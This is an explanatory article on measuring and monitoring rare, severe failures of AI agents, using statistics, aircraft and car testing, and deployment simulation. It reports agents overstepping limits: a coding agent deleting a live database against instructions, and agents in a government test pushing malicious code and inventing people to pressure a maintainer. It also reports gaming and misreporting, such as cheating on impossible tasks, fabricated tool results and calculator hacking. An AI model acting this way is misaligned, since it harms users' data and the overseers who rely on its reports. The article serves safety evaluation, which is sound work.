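# Verifying and Monitoring AI Agents for Rare, Severe Failures

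## What counts as a rare failure of an interactive agent

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually a large language model with supporting software, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions. It looks things up, edits files, sends messages or runs code, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and keep records. Ordinary testing finds most of the mistakes agents make, because they happen often. A few kinds are severe and very rare. A team can run thousands of tests without seeing one, then see several in the first month after releasing the agent to the public. Verifying and monitoring agents for rare, severe failures means finding out how often such mistakes happen and catching them when they do. The work draws on statistics, formal logic and the older practice of checking robots and vehicles.

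### Agents, sessions and trajectories

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the Claude models, defines an agent for its purposes as an AI system with tools it can use to act. A tool here is any function the model can call to reach beyond the conversation, such as a database query or a payment. A *session* is one complete run of the agent on one task or conversation, and a *trajectory* is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in that session.

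An agent's trajectory may not show what actually happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the world the agent acted on. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For severe failures, people usually care about the outcome, since nothing the agent writes to the customer afterwards will restore a deleted record.

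*Verification* is the production of evidence, by proof or by statistics, that a system meets a stated requirement. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of an IEEE working group, sets out the main ways of getting such evidence. A mathematical proof covers every behaviour of its subject, including behaviours nobody has tried. But engineers often cannot prove anything about a complex system directly, so they prove it about a simplified model, and the result holds only as far as the model matches the system. With a language-model agent, the provable part tends to be the software around the language model. An engineer might prove that a database gateway never passes on a delete command unless a field marked "confirmed" is set, and still not know whether the agent set that field truthfully.

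Testing before release runs the actual agent, often in a simulated setting, and counts failures. It needs no theory of how the agent works, but it does need enough sessions, and they must resemble real use. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR measured how long a task agents could complete at a success rate of 50% or 80%, and reported that they had too few tasks to do the same with confidence at 95%. One failure in a million is a success rate of 99.9999%, a much stricter standard, although METR was measuring whether agents finish their work, not whether they do damage on the way. Verifying such a low failure rate takes a very large number of sessions, which is calculated next.

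A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads a trajectory as it unfolds and reports, or acts on, a violation or a warning sign. Its advantage is that it runs on interactions with real customers. However, it cannot provide an estimate before release of how often the failure will happen, and detecting a problem does not determine how to respond to it. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but cannot by itself decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid bad conditions or stop altogether.

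### Why interaction makes rare failures harder to verify

When a system only answers questions, a tester writes a question, reads the answer and judges it, and the text contains nearly everything needed for that judgement. With an agent, the text is insufficient in several ways.

An interactive agent acts in sequence, and each action changes what it sees next. As a result, according to Anthropic, mistakes can propagate and compound. The number of possible trajectories also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With only two possible results at each of 50 steps, there are about a thousand trillion trajectories. A failure may need one particular combination of events, such as a timeout at step 12, a stale search result at step 30, and an instruction at step 41 that would have been harmless without the other two.

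Failures can also depend on state that nobody in the conversation can see. Files, account settings and permissions carry over from earlier sessions, so the same request to the same agent can be safe on one account and destructive on another. The agent itself changes this state as it works. Leahy and colleagues count a system's effects on its own environment among the sources of "unknown unknowns", conditions that designers did not anticipate and so could not include in their models.

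Users are part of the system, and they supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's coding product, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about their 750th session the share is over 40%. They also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, up from 5%. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. A deletion that a new user would have blocked at the approval prompt may go through for an experienced user, so the failure rate can change even when the model doesn't. A test that uses a fixed script for the user will miss this change.

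Finally, the harm may occur after the session ends. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists open problems for grant applicants, including how to identify rare, delayed or trajectory-dependent behaviour and how to estimate the probability of failures that may never appear in a finite set of tests.

### The records agent and its target event

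In a hypothetical example, a company runs a records agent that corrects addresses, merges duplicate accounts and handles billing requests. The agent conducts 1,000,000 sessions a month, with 50 tool calls in each. The company fears that the agent will permanently delete a customer's record without that customer's confirmation. It will tolerate this in one session per million, or an average of one deletion a month, but it fears the true rate is one in 100,000, or ten a month. The *tolerated rate* is a decision about acceptable harm, so the company cannot get it from measurement. Once the company has set that rate, it can use measurement to find out whether the agent's true rate is above or below it.

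Counting deletions requires first defining the *target event* so that every trajectory either contains it or does not. A case from April 2026 suggests that "permanent deletion without confirmation" does not meet this requirement. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports the founder's account that the agent met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. The volume held the company's live database.

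A grader would have marked the session as a permanent deletion on 26 April but not in May, because reports about the data's recovery changed. The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backup. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated 27 April, reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". On the same day, Railway's chief executive told the founder that the data was back, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that it had apparently been fully restored.

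Who caused the harm is also unclear. The OECD summary attributes it to the agent's decision. An earlier report by Tom's Hardware (2026) attributes it to both the agent, which deleted the database, and the provider's interface, which then wiped the backups as well. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, the same action would have been only a nuisance.

The records agent can run into both difficulties. Take two sessions.

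In session A, a customer asks the agent to merge two duplicate accounts. The agent deletes the older one without asking, which erases several years of history that the newer one lacks. The customer complains, and two days later an engineer restores the record from a backup.

In session B, a customer asks the agent to pause her billing. The agent finds no pause option and sets the account to "closed", which stops the billing. It never calls the delete function, but a nightly job that the company wrote years ago deletes closed accounts and their backups after two weeks. The customer discovers the loss when she returns in the autumn.

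Suppose one team defines a failure by the command, and counts any session where the agent called the delete function without the customer's confirmation. That definition includes session A but misses session B. Another team defines a failure by the result, and counts any session where the record is still missing a month later and the customer never agreed to lose it. That includes session B but not session A. Over a month, both teams might report exactly one failure and agree that the agent is performing within tolerance, even though the failures they counted affected different customers.

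A workable definition has to be specific on each point. For the records agent, a session contains the target event if a customer's record disappears that would still exist had the agent's tool calls in that session not run, the company cannot restore it within 30 days, and the customer had not agreed to its deletion before the relevant call. Under this definition, session B is a failure and session A is not, but the company should still keep session A because a single backup was all that prevented a failure. The causal condition includes deletions completed by a purge job or a cloud provider, which suits a company that wants to know how its whole deployment affects customers. A developer comparing two models would want a narrower condition. If an employee deletes a record by hand on the agent's bad advice, the event does not count because no tool call deleted the record. A company worried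 about such deletions should define and count them separately.

Under this definition, it may not be possible to judge a session until weeks after it ends. A monitor meant to prevent deletions therefore has to watch for something earlier, such as an unconfirmed command to delete or close an account. The word "agreed" is also still ambiguous, since "Yes, get rid of the old one" may refer to an account or to a phone number. Anthropic proposes that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a test task, and this sensible check applies here as well. Where the experts disagree, the definition needs another clause. Graders also make plain errors, which matter a great deal when almost every session is harmless, but that is a separate problem from an unclear definition.

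### The unit of exposure

A rate needs a denominator. *Exposure* is the number of sessions, actions or hours in which the target event could have happened. Suppose nine out of ten of the records agent's sessions are look-ups, in which it cannot change anything. One deletion a month is then one in a million sessions, or one in 100,000 of the sessions in which a deletion was possible. The first is the tolerated rate and the second is the feared rate, though the agent's behaviour is the same. Both are correct, so a rate is of little use unless the report states its denominator. The records agent's rates count all sessions, including look-ups. Leahy and colleagues give an example of a requirement that specifies its exposure clearly, which is fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways.

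The available data sometimes limits the choice between analysing sessions and analysing tool calls. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, but it cannot reliably link other customers' requests into sessions, so for those customers it analysed individual tool calls. It found that 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half of the traffic was software engineering, so the figure may not apply to a records office. If it did, 400,000 of the records agent's 50 million monthly calls would be irreversible, and the tolerated rate would allow one of those 400,000 to be an unconfirmed permanent deletion.

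### From a rate per session to a hazard per action

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies time until failure, describes risk within a session using the *hazard*. This is the chance that the event happens at a particular action, given that it has not happened yet and the session is still running.

Assume for the moment that the hazard is the same at every action, and call it h. The agent gets through one action without the event with probability 1 − h, and through L actions with probability (1 − h)^L. The chance that the event happens somewhere in the session is therefore

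1 − (1 − h)^L.

For the records agent, L is 50. Setting the expression equal to one in a million gives an h of about 2 in 100 million per tool call. The feared rate corresponds to 2 in 10 million. When h is this small, the formula gives nearly the same result as multiplying h by L, but the results differ when failures are frequent. With a hazard of 2% per call, multiplying gives a 100% chance of failure in 50 calls, whereas the formula gives 64%.

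The hazard may not be constant, though the best evidence concerns a different kind of failure, agents failing to finish their tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a constant hazard for each minute a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life: if it succeeds half the time on an hour's work, it succeeds a quarter of the time on two hours' work. Ord suggested that this is because long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. In February 2026, after another analyst, Gus Hamilton, had fitted a more flexible curve, Ord withdrew the hypothesis and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

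That conclusion may be premature because, as Ord himself noted in 2025, mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 10% per step and the other half 1%. The average at the first step is 5.5%. After twenty steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining tasks are mainly easy and the average is about 2.2%, although no task's hazard has changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot distinguish this effect from a hazard that falls within individual tasks, however much data is used.

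Running the same task repeatedly can help distinguish a falling hazard from differences between tasks. If half of all runs succeed, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time when every task has a 50% chance of success, but half the time when half the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail. The more often runs of the same task agree, the more of the apparent decline in hazard comes from differences between tasks. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and some evidence of a rising one for five leading models in the earlier data release. The later release is less clear. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the results for all ten leading models were consistent with a constant hazard. The analysis also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves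 like a short one carried on for longer.

None of these studies measured failures as rare as one in a million, and the hazard of deleting a record may have a different shape from the hazard of failing a programming task. For rare events, a session's risk depends only on the sum of the hazards at each call, so the shape doesn't matter while sessions stay at 50 calls, but it does if the company lets them grow to 200. With a constant hazard, a risk of one in a million per session becomes four in a million. If all the risk comes from a single step that each session contains once, it stays at one in a million. If the hazard rises in proportion to the number of calls already made, it becomes about sixteen in a million.

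### When a session can end in other ways

The formula also wrongly assumes that every session runs for exactly L actions unless the disaster happens. Real sessions also end when the agent finishes, gives up, asks a human, or reaches its operator's limit on calls. Each of these endings removes later chances for a deletion and changes which sessions remain. Simple requests finish in ten calls, while those still running at call 40 are complicated. If complicated requests are riskier at every call, the average hazard will seem to rise with the call number.

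*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) adapts a standard method from medical and engineering statistics to this problem. An attempt by the agent may end the run in authorised completion, in a safe stop (the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person), or in an "escape", which is an effect outside what the operator sanctioned. Otherwise the run continues. If the budget runs out first, the run is *censored*, meaning the observer knows that no escape happened up to that point but not what would have happened afterward.

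To find the chance of an escape within K attempts, take each attempt in turn, multiply the chance that the run is still going by the hazard of escape at that attempt, and add up the results. If the hazards are constant, with h for the target event and c for all other endings together, the sum simplifies to

h/(h + c) × [1 − (1 − h − c)^K].

The fraction in front is the share of all endings that are failures, and the chance of failure approaches it as the budget grows. The bracket is the chance that the run has ended in any way by attempt K. In Bouke's illustration, completion and escape are equally likely at each attempt and K is 10. The chance of escape is 9.2% if each has a hazard of 1% and 44.6% if each has a hazard of 10%, because far more runs have ended by attempt 10 at the higher hazard.

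Now suppose that 50 calls is only the average length of the records agent's sessions, and that each call has a 2% chance of ending the session harmlessly. The chance of deletion on each call stays at 2 in 100 million. Without a limit on calls, the chance of deletion per session is again one in a million. If the company cuts every session off at 50 calls, that chance falls to about 0.64 in a million, because many sessions still end well before the limit and none run past it.

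The more worrying change is in the other direction, toward longer sessions. Some requests cannot be completed by permitted means, like the billing pause for which no option existed, so the session continues until the agent gives up. If the chance of giving up is only 0.2% per call, these sessions last 500 calls on average, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of a deletion. That is the feared rate, even though the agent is no more likely than before to delete something at any single call. To keep the chance to one in a million per session, the company would have to stop these sessions after 52 calls or get the agent to give up sooner.

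The hazard probably does not stay constant while an agent is stuck. Of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits, and in thirteen the reports state that the agent carried on instead of stopping. Letting an agent flag a task for a human seems to help. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on 9% when it had this option. Bouke notes that the option may have made stopping more likely or cheating less attractive, and that the published totals are not enough to tell which. A rate measured under one budget does not necessarily apply under another, because an agent told that it has three calls left may act differently from one told that it has thirty.

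The hazard of an escape is also the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits, multiplied by the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. If the records database blocks 99 of every 100 unconfirmed deletions, a hazard of 2 in 100 million means that the agent attempts one at 2 calls in a million. The attempts are much easier to count than the deletions because they are a hundred times as frequent. As Bouke notes, the split does not cleanly assign blame, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment makes possible and what it has already blocked. But the company can use the split to see where to intervene, and in 20 of the 22 incidents the environment had let the effect through.

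All these calculations require logs that most people do not keep. Bouke reviewed 102 published safety evaluations of agents and found 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. In 79 of them, the results did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed. None of the 102 was published with everything the calculations require. For the records agent, one line per tool call would be enough, giving the call's number in the session, whether it attempted an unconfirmed deletion, whether the database carried out the deletion, and whether the session ended there and how.

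## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose the company has defined the target event and wants to show, before release, that the records agent causes it in fewer than one session per million. The most direct way is to run a great many test sessions and check whether any contains a deletion.

### A clean test run

Let p be the chance of the target event in a session. As with the actions within a session, n independent sessions all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. To turn this into a limit, find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

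(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If n independent sessions contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Showing that the failure rate is below the tolerated one in a million takes about 3 million sessions without a failure, or three months of the records agent's traffic. Only 300,000 are needed to rule out the feared rate of one in 100,000.

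"95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of one in a million or worse would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. An agent whose true rate is exactly one in a million, which the company has said it can accept, would fail the test 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing 3 million sessions without a deletion, an agent needs a true rate of about one in 28 million.

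### When some sessions fail

A test that allows a few failures is fairer to good agents, but it takes longer. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer in n sessions is the binomial sum

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i).

The upper end of the exact 95% interval for p (the Clopper–Pearson interval) is the rate at which this sum equals 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of k or more failures equals 2.5%. Three deletions in 3 million sessions give an estimate of one in a million and an interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 in a million. The agent's true failure rate could therefore be as low as about a fifth of the company's limit or as high as almost three times that limit.

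To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs only an upper limit and can assign the whole 5% chance of error to it. The table gives the number of sessions required for each number of permitted failures, and the chance that an agent with a failure rate of one in four million will pass. The company has to choose a row before the test starts, because extending the test after each failure means checking the data repeatedly, which requires different statistics.

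| Deletions permitted | Sessions needed | Chance that an agent with a rate of one in 4 million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 47% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 67% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 79% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 87% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 95% |

Measuring the failure rate takes more sessions than showing that it is below a given bound. In n sessions, an agent with failure rate p fails np times on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np) when p is small. The relative error of the measured rate is therefore about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p sessions. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million sessions, more than eight years of the records agent's traffic.

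Telling the tolerated rate from the feared rate is much easier, because they differ by a factor of ten. A million sessions would produce one deletion on average at the tolerated rate and ten at the feared rate. If the company accepts an agent with four or fewer deletions, it will wrongly accept one at the feared rate about 3% of the time and wrongly reject one at the tolerated rate about 0.4% of the time. But an agent that passes could still have a rate of two or three deletions per million sessions.

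### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system would run for ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

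Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

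Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The same problem can arise when a company uses a second language model to check the first. If the agent attempts a wrongful deletion in one session in a thousand and the checker misses one wrongful deletion in a thousand, one will get through in only one session in a million, provided that the checker does no worse on the cases the agent gets wrong.

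*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied similar calculations to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles if they were 20% safer, and 215 billion if they were 5% safer.

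The number of years in these examples depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant accepts the 8.8 billion miles but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years instead of 400. But that many cars would already be on public roads, so this would no longer be testing before release.

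Software agents are easier to copy than cars. If a session of the records agent lasts five minutes and the company runs 1,000 at once, 3 million sessions take about ten days. Butler and Finelli allowed a similar exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them very fast in testing, though they noted that someone must also determine whether each output is correct. So I would not apply their pessimism about failure rates of one in a billion to a rate of one in a million. But every test session needs a realistic customer, a database that behaves like the real one, and a reliable way to tell whether a record was lost.

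### What prior evidence can save

The calculations so far leave out everything the company knew about the agent before the test. Bayesian statistics represents that knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates those probabilities with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if we have no useful prior knowledge about a program and it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 3 million sessions without a deletion, the records agent would have a 50% chance of completing the next 3 million without one, and a 75% chance of completing the next month's 1 million.

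A stronger prior improves these odds, but it has to be very strong. In one of the paper's examples, an observer can test a program for only a thousand hours but wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing. The observer essentially has to believe that the program already has those odds before the test begins.

Few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor commits to a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is no more than one in 10 million", and then uses the most pessimistic prior that agrees with it. In this case, that prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10 million and the other 10% just above one in a million, where an unacceptable agent is most likely to survive the test. Write c for the initial confidence, g for the rate in the statement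 and T for the tolerated rate. After n clean sessions, the confidence that the agent meets the tolerated rate is at least

c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − T)^n].

If c is 90%, the company reaches 95% confidence after about 830,000 clean sessions instead of 3 million. If c is 80%, it needs 1.7 million. If c is 50%, it needs 3.3 million, so the prior doesn't reduce the amount of testing. If c is 95%, it needs no tests, because it has already assumed the confidence that testing was meant to establish.

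The method is conservative about everything except c, so the argument depends on the evidence for c. That evidence must be separate from the test results, or the company counts the same sessions twice. It must also apply to this agent, with these tools and customers. The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that the sessions are independent.

A good track record provides only limited evidence that a new agent will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a 90% chance, the company would need eight earlier agents, all known to have a failure rate of one in 10 million or less. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would have taken 30 million sessions without a failure for each agent. The new agent would also have to resemble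 the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

Prior confidence is easier to defend for a small part of the system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety-critical functions in separate, simple components. If the database gateway accepts a delete command only after the customer has clicked a confirmation link, engineers can examine the gateway without understanding the language model. Their confidence would cover only the delete command, so it would not apply to session B, in which the agent closed an account and an old purge job then deleted the data.

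### Sessions that are not separate trials

The rule of three counts independent sessions that resemble real use. Testers often have far fewer of these than their logs suggest.

Suppose the company writes 3,000 test requests, chosen at random from the kinds customers make, and runs each 1,000 times, for a total of 3 million sessions. Suppose also that a few requests are dangerous and cause a deletion in 1% of runs, while the rest never do. A thousand runs will almost certainly expose a dangerous request, so a test with no deletions is good evidence that none of the 3,000 is dangerous. But by the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 customer requests could still be dangerous. Since these fail 1% of the time, the overall failure rate could be as high as one in 100,000, so the company would have run 3 million sessions without ruling out the feared rate. If dangerous requests failed every time, the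 upper limit on the failure rate would be one in 1,000.

The company would do much better to run 300,000 different requests ten times each. Ten runs expose a dangerous request only about 10% of the time, but with 100 times as many requests, the limit still falls to about one in a million.

Survey statisticians use a general correction for correlated samples. If each request runs m times and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same request, the effective number of sessions is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For a rare failure, ρ is close to the chance that a second run fails given that the first one did. With ρ at 1% and m at 1,000, the 3 million sessions count as about 270,000 independent ones. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because they would need to see how often a request that failed once fails again.

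Counting actions instead of sessions makes the problem worse. In 60,000 sessions, the records agent makes 3 million tool calls. A tester who sees no deletions could report a rate below one in a million calls. But at 50 calls per session, that still allows a deletion in up to one in 20,000 sessions, which is five times the feared rate.

Different requests can also fail for the same reason. All the sessions use the same model, instructions and database, so one change to the search tool can make thousands of sessions riskier at once. A test run before that change doesn't measure the added risk, however many sessions it included.

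### The AISI test of 122 runs

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a test of their hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI found 19 actions outside the test's scope, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

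Of the 122 runs, 10 went wrong, which is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but that is the number of actions per run, not the share of runs that went wrong.

Even this interval treats the runs as independent trials of one system, although they came from seven models. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21% (interval 10% to 36%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (interval 0.07% to 15%). The other five models had no out-of-scope runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, so even if they all behaved alike, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7%.

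The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for using accounts and files it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals suggest, but the published summary gives too little detail to estimate by how much.

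None of these figures is an estimate of how often the models would do this in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI also published figures for this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it, so the rate across all its evaluations could be quite different. It is now auditing earlier evaluations for behaviour it may have missed, and says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Ten runs can show only that the behaviour is possible, which a single run with the behaviour would also have shown.

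### After a failure and a fix

Suppose the records agent deletes a record in test session 1,200,000. Engineers find the cause, change the agent's instructions, and run the test again. This time 3 million sessions pass without a deletion.

The company can claim with 95% confidence that the repaired agent's failure rate is below one in a million, provided that the new sessions are independent and realistic and that this is the only retest. The claim is weaker if the company would have kept fixing and retesting until it got a clean result. If the fixes don't work and the failure rate stays at one in a million, the agent has a 5% chance of passing each retest and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The company should therefore report every attempt.

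The company cannot save time by discarding the failure and adding the first 1.2 million sessions to another 1.8 million, because those early sessions tested a different agent. If it argues that the fix changed almost nothing and the old sessions still count, then the old failure counts too. One failure in 4.2 million sessions gives an upper limit of 1.13 in a million, which is above the tolerated rate.

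Rerunning the failed request is a sensible check on a repair, but it provides little evidence that the repair worked. If the request caused a deletion once in 1,000 runs, 100 reruns would all be clean about 90% of the time even without a fix. A successful repair may also have introduced a different fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by it. This applies strongly to language models, because a new sentence in the instructions can affect sessions that have nothing to do with deletion.

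Removing one fault may also do little to reduce the failure rate. Common faults tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and each contributes less to the rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An agent with many such faults can keep failing in new ways after its engineers have correctly fixed the cause of every failure they have seen. Suppose the company releases the repaired agent after 3,000 sessions without a failure because it understands the original bug. The test supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000, and confidence in any lower rate depends on the engineers being right about the repair.

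## Simulating a deployment before release

A failure rate measured in testing predicts the rate after release only if the test sessions resemble real ones. Suppose one in 100 of the records agent's sessions contains a request that it cannot carry out as asked, like the billing pause, and that it wrongly deletes a record in one in 10,000 of those sessions and never in any other. Its overall failure rate is then one in a million, which the company tolerates. A tester would measure a rate of one in 20,000 if half of the test sessions contained such a request, and zero if none did.

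The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind of session, weighted by that kind's share of the traffic. A tester who knew all the shares could correct for an unusual mix of test sessions, but nobody can list every kind of session in advance. Testers can instead reuse real conversations, which contain each kind in roughly its true proportion.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

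OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a method of this kind in June 2026 under the name *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
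2. Have the new model write the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, then freeze it. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

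If the graders changed between steps 4 and 5, a difference in the rates could come from the graders instead of the model. Freezing them prevents this but doesn't make them accurate. The forecast predicts the rate the graders will measure after release, which may differ from the true rate.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four ChatGPT models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used GPT-5 to check for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to inventing a tool's results. They excluded business customers, software developers' traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so the misbehaviour rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

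The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the main test. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, one per category for each of three models. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of 1.5 times. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

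The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this simple forecast, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows cases per 100,000 responses for three categories where simulation did better, then three where it did worse.

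| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model does arithmetic with its web-browsing tool while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply from GPT-5.2's level, to 1.7 cases per 100,000. Instead it roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have been more accurate, though still too low by a factor of about three.

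Simulation did better where rates changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was more accurate than using the previous model's rate. But a developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much, so this result is little help in deciding when to trust a forecast.

The method was more reliable at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, covers only some of the categories. In the 13 cases where Williams and colleagues could compare the two, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the existing test in 7.

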